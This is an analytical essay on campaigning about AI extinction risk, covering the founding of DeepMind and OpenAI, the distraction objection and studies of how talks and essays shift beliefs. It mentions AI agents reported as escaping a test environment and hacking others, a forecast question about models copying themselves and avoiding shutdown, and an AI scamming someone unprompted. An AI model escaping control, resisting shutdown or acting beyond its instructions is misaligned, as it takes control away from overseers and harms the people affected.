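Fear of AI played a much more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

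In 1993 Vernor Vinge expected little from warnings, because anyone who held back would only let someone else get there first. Altman saw nearly the same argument as a reason to start a laboratory.

OpenAI's founders feared both AI and whoever might control it. In a November 2015 email, which OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and added that Musk might end up creating one too. DeepMind, which found its first big investor at the Singularity Summit, had thus become one of the reasons for having OpenAI.

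Musk and Altman later described their motives under oath, when Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk had worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. Altman testified that the founders did not think any one person should control AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). He also said he almost did not start the company, because Google seemed so far ahead.

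A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk was seeking more than $150 billion and Altman was defending his company, so each had a strong reason to make his motives sound noble. The 2015 emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were not addressing a jury.

Campaigners can claim some of the credit or blame for the founding of OpenAI. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and DT Next quotes Altman as saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Musk's fears also did not stop him from launching another AI company, xAI, in 2023, after he had left OpenAI. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge remarked on this before the jury came in, saying that "despite these risks" Musk was creating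 a company in the same space.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

These cases count against awareness-raising only if the companies would otherwise have started later, smaller or not at all, and there are reasons to think they would have. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, reports that a partner at Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, championed DeepMind when most people saw AI as a dead end. A founder who spends a year pursuing one investor probably has few others. Altman recalled, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), that even in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. Because so few people took AGI seriously, the circle of people who worried about it was one of the best places to look for money to build it.

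But £2 million is not a large sum, and Hassabis had a hit video game and well-cited research behind him. He had been planning a career in AI since he was about 20, so he would surely have kept trying. Money became easier to find after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition program that Sutskever helped to create, showed much of the industry how well neural networks could work. I'd guess that without the Summit DeepMind would have started a year or two later, and perhaps missed some of the researchers it hired early. OpenAI's effect is harder to judge. Google would have kept developing AI without it, but with one fewer rival pushing it to move quickly.

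A year or two matters a lot if safety researchers need more time, which is exactly what many campaigners believe.

Some of the same people and events also supported safety work. Thiel was a major donor to the Singularity Institute, which ran the Summits and studied how to make advanced AI safe. After a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Musk signed an open letter calling for research on AI's potential pitfalls and gave $10 million to fund it. By Roytburg's account, he gave OpenAI at least $38 million, nearly four times as much, but not all of that can be counted as money for building AI, because OpenAI also employed safety researchers, among them Paul Christiano.

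Knowing about the danger may also have changed how the companies behaved. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google, they got a contract putting any future AGI under an ethics board, according to one of Hodson's sources. People who had never heard the warnings might not have asked for such a contract. But the board was probably a weak check, since Google and DeepMind did not make its members' names public, and another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it.

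It is therefore plausible that early awareness-raising both sped up AI and made the leading companies more careful. Nobody can confidently estimate the net effect. The objection is still serious because its supporters can cite named people, dates and sums of money, which is more specific evidence than there is for most claims about the effects of a lecture.

This objection applies mainly to audiences who can build AI or fund it. A retired teacher who attends a talk at a library in Issaquah is not going to start an AI company. The effect also depends on the message. An investor who hears that AI is dangerous, immensely powerful and impossible to stop has a reason to build it first, as Altman did, whereas hearing that governments could stop it by controlling a few chip factories is a reason to lobby them instead.

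The objection is also much weaker now than it was in 2010. OpenAI is worth roughly $730 billion, and investors already know that AI might be important. The objection may still apply to governments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers called as an expert witness, told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that the winner-takes-all struggle is itself a threat to humanity. A head of government could act on the first point alone and order a massive national project to build AGI first.

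### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing to people, for example through discrimination, invasion of privacy or worse conditions at work. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and said that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

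Some AI researchers agree. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, answered AI Impacts' survey on extinction and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey did not specify how AI would kill everyone, and that such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. A writer in The Wire Science asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction, and suggests that this is far easier for them than dealing with the harm they already cause. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make the dangers they describe easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

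These critics make at least three claims: that extinction talk makes the public less worried about present harms, takes time and money away from dealing with them, and helps companies avoid regulation. The first is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested it on 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

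In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how big its impact would be.

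The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. They did not lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and in February those ratings rose by 0.18 points. In June, participants rated immediate harms as much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This fits the view of Katja Grace, who co-led the AI Impacts survey. She told Scientific American that the different concerns "all add together" as a reason to be careful.

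The May experiment produced one contrary result: people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so some striking results were likely by chance, and after they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In June they found no drop, and the estimate was slightly positive. The June experiment is better evidence because it had more participants and each of them rated every outcome. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June experiment could not have detected an effect that existed only in Britain.

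The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. They cannot show what happens after a three-night lecture series or a six-week course, or whether years of such news would have a different effect. They also do not address the critics' other claims. Participants could rate every danger highly at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an afternoon on superintelligence is unavailable for biased hiring software. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

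In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since any sensible regulation has to deal with both. He adds that, as engineers take for granted, the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. To set aside the danger from AI, someone would therefore have to be extremely sure that it is tiny, and *Nature*'s editors did not have nearly enough evidence for that.

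Price is right that the principle rules out ignoring the danger, but it does not determine how much of an evening an organiser should spend on it. He accepts that time and money are limited, and a small chance of extinction can deserve serious study without taking up the whole programme.

It is fair to ask whether talk of extinction serves AI companies' interests when it comes from chief executives who signed the Statement on AI Risk and kept building AI. The same complaint makes little sense against PauseAI or MIRI, which want governments to halt the companies' most advanced work.

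The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms applies to particular messages, above all those that treat present harms as trivial or take up officials' limited time with extinction alone. Organisers can often avoid it by covering both, as the AI Safety Awareness Project and Humans in Control do. This need not weaken their main argument, because an AI that scams somebody without instructions is both a present harm and a small example of a machine doing what nobody asked.

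## Do talks, lessons and essays change what people believe?

On average, people become a little more concerned about AI risk after a talk, essay or news item about it. Several researchers and organisers have measured this, mostly by asking people the same questions before and after. It is much less certain how much of the change is genuine and how long it lasts.

### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the most detailed study of a live event. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections beforehand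 from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals and values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

Attendees answered anonymously on their phones or computers. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also rated their confidence in that answer and their agreement with the Statement on AI Risk.

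About 180 people attended, of whom 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second. Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Counting each range as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is a shift of only one range.

People who knew less about the subject moved more:

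| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| All matched attendees | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

The bottom row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. That person must have moved up, because the four groups account for only 28 of the 29 people who did. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts were better able to follow Kestin's objections. That is possible, but only two experts moved at all, so the pattern may be due to chance.

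People's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs, but a fluent speaker with a weak argument would also make people more confident. An hour with one author is little basis for becoming so much surer about such a hard forecasting question.

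### What the six-point rise amounts to

The average can be rebuilt from the table by multiplying each group's size by its change and adding up the results:

15 × 12 + 31 × 10 + 32 × 3 + 10 × (−4) = 180 + 310 + 96 − 40 = 546

Dividing 546 by the 88 people in the four groups gives 6.2 points, close to the 6.4 that Kestin and Soares found. The difference comes from rounding and from the person who had heard nothing before.

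The 46 people with little or moderate familiarity contributed 490 of the 546 points, or about 90%, though they were only about half of the group. The average therefore depends heavily on who attended. Given the same talk and the same responses, an audience who had all heard a little about the subject would have moved by 12 points, compared with 3 for an audience who had all read a great deal. An organiser who wants a large effect could try to invite people who know little about the subject, although they are the least likely to come.

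The average also leaves out about 91 people who attended but did not complete both surveys. The 89 who completed both moved by an average of 6.4 points. If nobody else changed their mind, the average for the whole audience of 180 was about 3 points (89 × 6.4 ÷ 180), half the published figure.

That assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because some of the missing people may have left early after finding Soares unconvincing, and their estimates could have fallen. For the rise to disappear, though, the missing 91 would have had to lower their estimates by more than 6 points on average. This seems unlikely, because only six of the 89 lowered theirs at all.

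The wide ranges make individual changes hard to interpret. A move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. But the width of the ranges cannot explain the whole result. If all 29 people who moved up had moved one range, and the six who moved down had also moved one range, the average would have risen by at most 5.8 points. It rose by more than that, so at least one person must have moved up more than one range.

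### Other reasons the audience might have moved

The two surveys were about an hour apart, so the lack of a comparison group matters less than it would for a six-week course.

Demand effects are a bigger problem. Anonymous answers help, as Kestin and Soares say, but some people will still have wanted to please the speaker. Politeness could even produce the pattern in the table, since people with no settled view have less reason to resist the answer the speaker wants. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and hearing an hour of argument might have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

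Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book it promoted and co-wrote the study, and his institute wants governments to halt frontier AI development. Kestin, the other author, ran the conversation. They acknowledged most of the study's weaknesses and reported the fall among experts, but someone with less at stake might have put the 6-point rise in the abstract instead of the rise in the median from 50% to 70%.

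They also report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up, and the ratio compares this result with what would be expected if each had tossed a coin to decide whether to move up or down. This makes chance a very poor explanation, but the ratio would be the same if the audience was only being polite.

The audience was also very unusual. At Harvard, 57% of the matched attendees put the risk at 40% or more before Soares spoke. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question, without the instruction to assume unimpeded development, and gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. It is hard to know which way this biases the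 result, because people who choose to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may be easier to persuade than others, or may already have heard the arguments that would have persuaded them.

Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so that share had almost no room to rise. Afterwards 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Agreeing with this statement is easy, and is weak evidence that people see AI as a pressing issue. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as an important issue.

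### Whether the effect lasts

Kestin and Soares did not contact the audience again. The best evidence on how long a change of mind lasts comes from a 2016 experiment that Scott Alexander ran on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and described in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*.

Alexander assigned readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random. Four argued that AI is dangerous: a long popular explainer from the website Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own FAQ about superintelligence, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The control group read an unrelated essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether people live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. Seventy percent said they finished it.

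Average concern about AI risk was 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale after people read about it than before. The groups that read about AI risk also ended up significantly more concerned than the control group. Alexander found no significant difference between the effects of the four essays, although they varied a lot in length and style.

Alexander also asked readers about separate steps in the argument. After reading, they thought it more likely that a superintelligence would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would defeat humans if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1). They were also slightly more inclined to expect human-level AI before 2100 (from 5.7 to 5.9). Alexander had expected the essays to affect these answers differently, because they focused on different steps, but he found little sign of this. He suggested that people who became more worried in general may have raised their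 answers to almost every question. If so, they were responding more to the overall impression than to particular arguments.

A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained, and readers of all four essays were still more concerned than the control group. But only about 2,350 of the roughly 3,600 people who took the first survey took the second, and they may have been the most interested. If everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view, the average effect after a month would have been about 0.2 points instead of 0.3.

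Alexander tried to guard against demand effects by giving the first set of questions to only half of the participants, so that the others would have no earlier answer to raise. Both halves ended up with similar views. One reader objected that participants could easily tell the control essay from the others and might have agreed out of politeness. Alexander replied that people kept telling him they did not understand what their essay had to do with AI risk, so not everyone had guessed the design. The reader answered that people might still be more willing to agree with someone who is trying to persuade them, and wondered whether the result would hold for "someone less beloved than you". Alexander hoped to address this with a follow-up a year later, when people might have forgotten which essay they had read.

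The participants were fans of a blog that often discussed AI, and about 60% of them already knew the debate fairly well.

### News items and short texts

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults with no connection to AI risk through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, and each group read one news article or watched one video about the danger from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos were more effective than articles.

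The Observatory also asked participants which events might cause human extinction in the next century. It counted their awareness as raised if they ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item, with an average of 40%. This is a poor test of belief, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI more easily, whether or not the video convinced them. The measure also counts people who ranked AI lower afterwards as unchanged, whereas the averages for the extinction estimate reflect changes in both directions.

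In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven more items and 350 Americans. Estimates rose by 11 points after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, by about 9 after items from CNN and CNBC, and by about 4 after a Fox News article. They also rose by about 4 after another *Time* article, by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, and the researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with the smallest increases after the two Fox items.

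The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade better. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, compared with just under 60% for Fox. But the outlets' items also differed in content and speakers, and a group of 50 is too small to rule out chance for most of these differences. A fair test would show participants the same article under different logos.

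Neither study had a control group or a later survey. One result from the second shows why a comparison matters. Before seeing anything, 12.3% of the April participants mentioned AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in December. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but it is a rise of 78%. ChatGPT had become famous in between, and an organiser whose course ran over those months could easily have taken credit for a similar change.

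Noah Wilson's pilot study of 100 people has a more basic weakness, because he didn't ask participants what they thought before they read anything. Each person read one of four short texts, which covered expert opinion, machines that pursue their goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, and a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned, including 21% who chose "much more concerned". These answers may overstate the effect, because it is awkward to tell someone, especially a friend or relative, that their text did nothing.

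Wilson also misread an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had moderately increased concern. That number measures how much the four texts differed from each other, not how much they changed readers' minds, and the differences were not significant. To measure the effect of reading, he needed a comparison group who read something unrelated. The 80 strangers in the study cost him $125.71, so a comparison group of 20 more would have cost about $30.

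### What counterarguments do

AI Impacts tested individual arguments in four small polls of the American public, with about 570 participants in all. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

In the first poll, every argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged, even though many of those who lowered theirs called the argument fairly compelling. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split this uneven would happen about one time in 80. AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of the main poll. About 20% of its 500 participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

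The AI Impacts poll seems to conflict with the Harvard result, where Kestin raised objections and most of those who changed their minds still moved towards Soares's view. One likely reason is that Soares could answer the objections, while the poll included no replies to its counterarguments. A reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would be easy to test. The audiences also differed, and people who buy books about the end of the world may find objections less appealing than paid survey participants do.

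So showing a counterargument can affect beliefs more than the argument itself does. This is awkward for a speaker who wants to inform people, because a fairer talk may leave the audience less worried than when they arrived. It is also a reason to distrust large effects from one-sided material. If a few lines of criticism can reverse the change, it may not survive the listener's first conversation with a sceptical friend.

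AI Impacts also included a control argument. It presented this to participants as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, like the others, but the text said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The control ranked third worst of the eleven arguments at raising people's estimates, roughly as a control should, but participants rated it the third most compelling.

Other details suggest that many of the numbers were not firm beliefs. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons than when they typed a number or used a slider, perhaps because buttons for under 1% and for 1–5% made low answers seem reasonable. Sliders also produced more movement in both directions, presumably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. The Harvard survey also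 offered fixed ranges, so its 50.5% starting point might have been different if people had typed their own numbers.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. Participants were told that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%". Their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the 5% figure would have reassured many of them. A speaker who quotes the same survey to an audience as worried as the one at Harvard could reassure many listeners too.

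### Messages people prefer

Campaign groups often test which messages people like best. As the music argument shows, this is different from testing which ones change beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find the messages most likely to make people act. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time, from a set of 18 short messages on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk came last overall and only fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

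This method makes people choose between messages, so one theme has to come last even if every message works. The ranking cannot show whether the extinction messages made people more worried, less worried or neither. It is useful to a campaigner who has to pick one slogan, but less useful to a lecturer who has an hour to cover several themes.

Other studies point in a similar direction, though all of them are weak on this question. In the AI Impacts polls, arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates the most, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents. In Wilson's pilot, the story about gradually losing control had the highest average effect and the explanation of machines' literal goals had the lowest, though the difference could be chance. The idea of a machine that resists its makers is the core of most AI risk talks, but it may be the hardest part to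 convey in a few paragraphs.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a way to combine the two. In July and August 2026, this research firm held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about messages on AI risk. It found that a three-stage story worked with all of them. The story starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moves on to OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking others, and ends with future catastrophe. The escape gives listeners a recent event to think about before the speaker asks them to imagine a much worse one. But focus groups are small, and a favourable reaction during a message may not last until the next day.

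### Controlled experiments since 2025

The strongest evidence that reading about extinction changes beliefs comes from Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which also tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found rises of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in June 2024 that was no longer significant after they corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect is probably real but small, and they came to suspect that their capability question mixed up how likely a catastrophe was with how bad it would be.

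Experts have been harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics. Each read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including one that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly. Those who read warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant.

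The warnings may still have had some effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large change. But the result is evidence against the idea that experts will be persuaded as soon as they see the argument. Field found that many knew little or nothing about basic ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% did not know of instrumental convergence, or knew only its name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the least were also the least worried, and Field suggests that their scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

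Wilson had reached much the same conclusion about the public. But people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, so the link could just as easily run the other way. Some of Field's participants disagreed with what they read for specific reasons. One complained that a text extended past trends into the future as if nothing could slow them down, an objection that reading more of the same would not have answered.

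UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a related experiment. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates from 2026 to 2060. People who read an early date became slightly more worried about their jobs, but their views about government safety nets did not change significantly. A small rise in worry may not be enough to change what people want from government, though the case for informing the public assumes that it is.

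### How the results compare

The studies used different scales, so the simplest way to compare them is to express the change in the average answer as a share of the whole scale. This comparison is rough because a point on a scale of concern doesn't measure the same thing as a percentage point of probability.

| What people saw | People | Average rise | Share of scale | Comparison group | Follow-up |
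|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard book talk, 2026 | 89 | 6.4 points out of 100 | 6% | None | None |
| Long essays, 2016 | About 3,600 | 0.5 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 6% | Read an unrelated essay | Two thirds left after a month |
| News items, December 2022 | 500 | 6.8 points out of 100 | 7% | None | None |
| News items, April 2023 | 350 | About 4 to 11 points out of 100 | 4–11% | None | None |
| Short arguments without counterarguments | About 500 | 1.3 points out of 100 | 1% | Read an argument about music | None |
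| Headlines, February 2024 | 3,000 | 0.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 7% | Read nothing | None |
| Headlines, June 2024 | 4,800 | 0.25 on a scale of 1 to 5; 0.31 on a scale of 1 to 10 | 6%; 3% | Read nothing | None |

Most of the rises are between 3% and 7% of the scale, whether people read five headlines or sat through an hour of discussion. People may respond less to the quality of the argument than to hearing that someone takes the danger seriously, which a headline can convey nearly as well as a lecture. But the Harvard audience was already very worried, so an hour's talk might have a larger effect on people who are not.

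The studies with a comparison group also found effects, so politeness and repeated questioning probably do not explain everything. However, giving the comparison group an unrelated essay or a blank page does not fully rule out demand effects, where people give the answers they think the researchers want. AI Impacts came closest to ruling these out, by presenting the music argument as a threat, and it also found the smallest effect. Geoff Anders's classes moved students in the same direction over three sessions, but had no comparison.

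The results conflict most clearly on whether newcomers change their views more than other people do. At Harvard, people who knew a little shifted their views four times as far as people who knew a great deal. In 2016, Alexander's readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 points for all readers, and he did not consider these figures very different.

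But the gap is larger than that comparison suggests, because the average for everyone includes the newcomers, who made up 38% of the participants. If both figures cover the same mix of essays, an overall average of 0.5 points means the other 62% moved by only about 0.3, less than half as far as the newcomers. Alexander was right that his data were noisy, but they fit the Harvard pattern better than his conclusion does. Field's experts, who hardly moved, also fit it, although many of them were experts in machine learning but new to AI safety.

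The same talk therefore seems likely to move newcomers more than people who know the debate, but newcomers don't always move a lot. Most participants in the AI Impacts polls had probably never studied AI risk, and they moved by about one point. Newcomers' new views may also be the easiest to reverse, although Alexander found that his less familiar readers' new views seemed to fade over a month at about the same rate as everyone else's. His data on this were noisy.

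None of these researchers randomly assigned people to attend a live talk or take a course, which is the experiment organisers most need. An organiser could run it without much difficulty when an event has more applicants than seats, by drawing lots for the places. A month later, someone with no visible connection to the speaker could send all the applicants the same anonymous questions, with those about AI hidden among others about pandemics, war and climate change.

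## Does long discussion bring opposing views together?

Most participants in those studies heard one speaker or read one text and had nobody to argue with. Discussion might do more, but informed opponents who debated AI risk for weeks still disagreed widely at the end. The evidence comes mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions. Kestin and Soares found most self-described experts unmoved after an hour, whereas FRI gave people with settled views much more time.

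### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others of their own type and revised them. FRI then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated and revised their forecasts again. People typically spent dozens of hours on this, and FRI rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

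AI experts and superforecasters didn't persuade each other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

When FRI published these results in July 2023, critics blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction and could not absorb them while also considering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had by contrast spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people considered AI overhyped, and he had no answer ready for them.

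### Eight weeks with an opponent

By then FRI had run a smaller, more intensive project, in April and May 2023, that helps to test these complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

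The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might settle their disagreement. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online forum turned combative. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern and questioned outside experts on AI risk. They put in a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

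At the start and the end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Average before | Average after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

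The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their average fell, so they did not move in any clear direction.

The debate deserves little credit even for the fifth. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how far 22 similar people would have moved just by reading the news that spring.

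Opponents in adversarial collaborations often keep their original views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify either way.

### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They judged each one by how much its possible answers would change people's forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer was. By this standard, an event that would alarm everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions.

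The most useful question for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%.

Its value is easiest to see in one typical pair, to whom the researchers gave the names Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap would widen to about 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would barely move, leaving a gap of 19.2. Blake thought a positive finding 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The expected gap is then:

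0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

The best question anyone could find would probably bring these two about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues, using a logarithmic measure of disagreement, estimated 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap.

Even this small gain depends on whose odds one uses. By Yael's odds, the average of the two possible forecasts is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9%, which is where Yael began. Any consistent forecaster's average would equal their starting forecast, because a person who expected to become less worried would already be less worried. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a positive finding is less likely than Yael does. If organisers hope that a future event will prove their point to the other side, the other side is probably hoping for the same thing.

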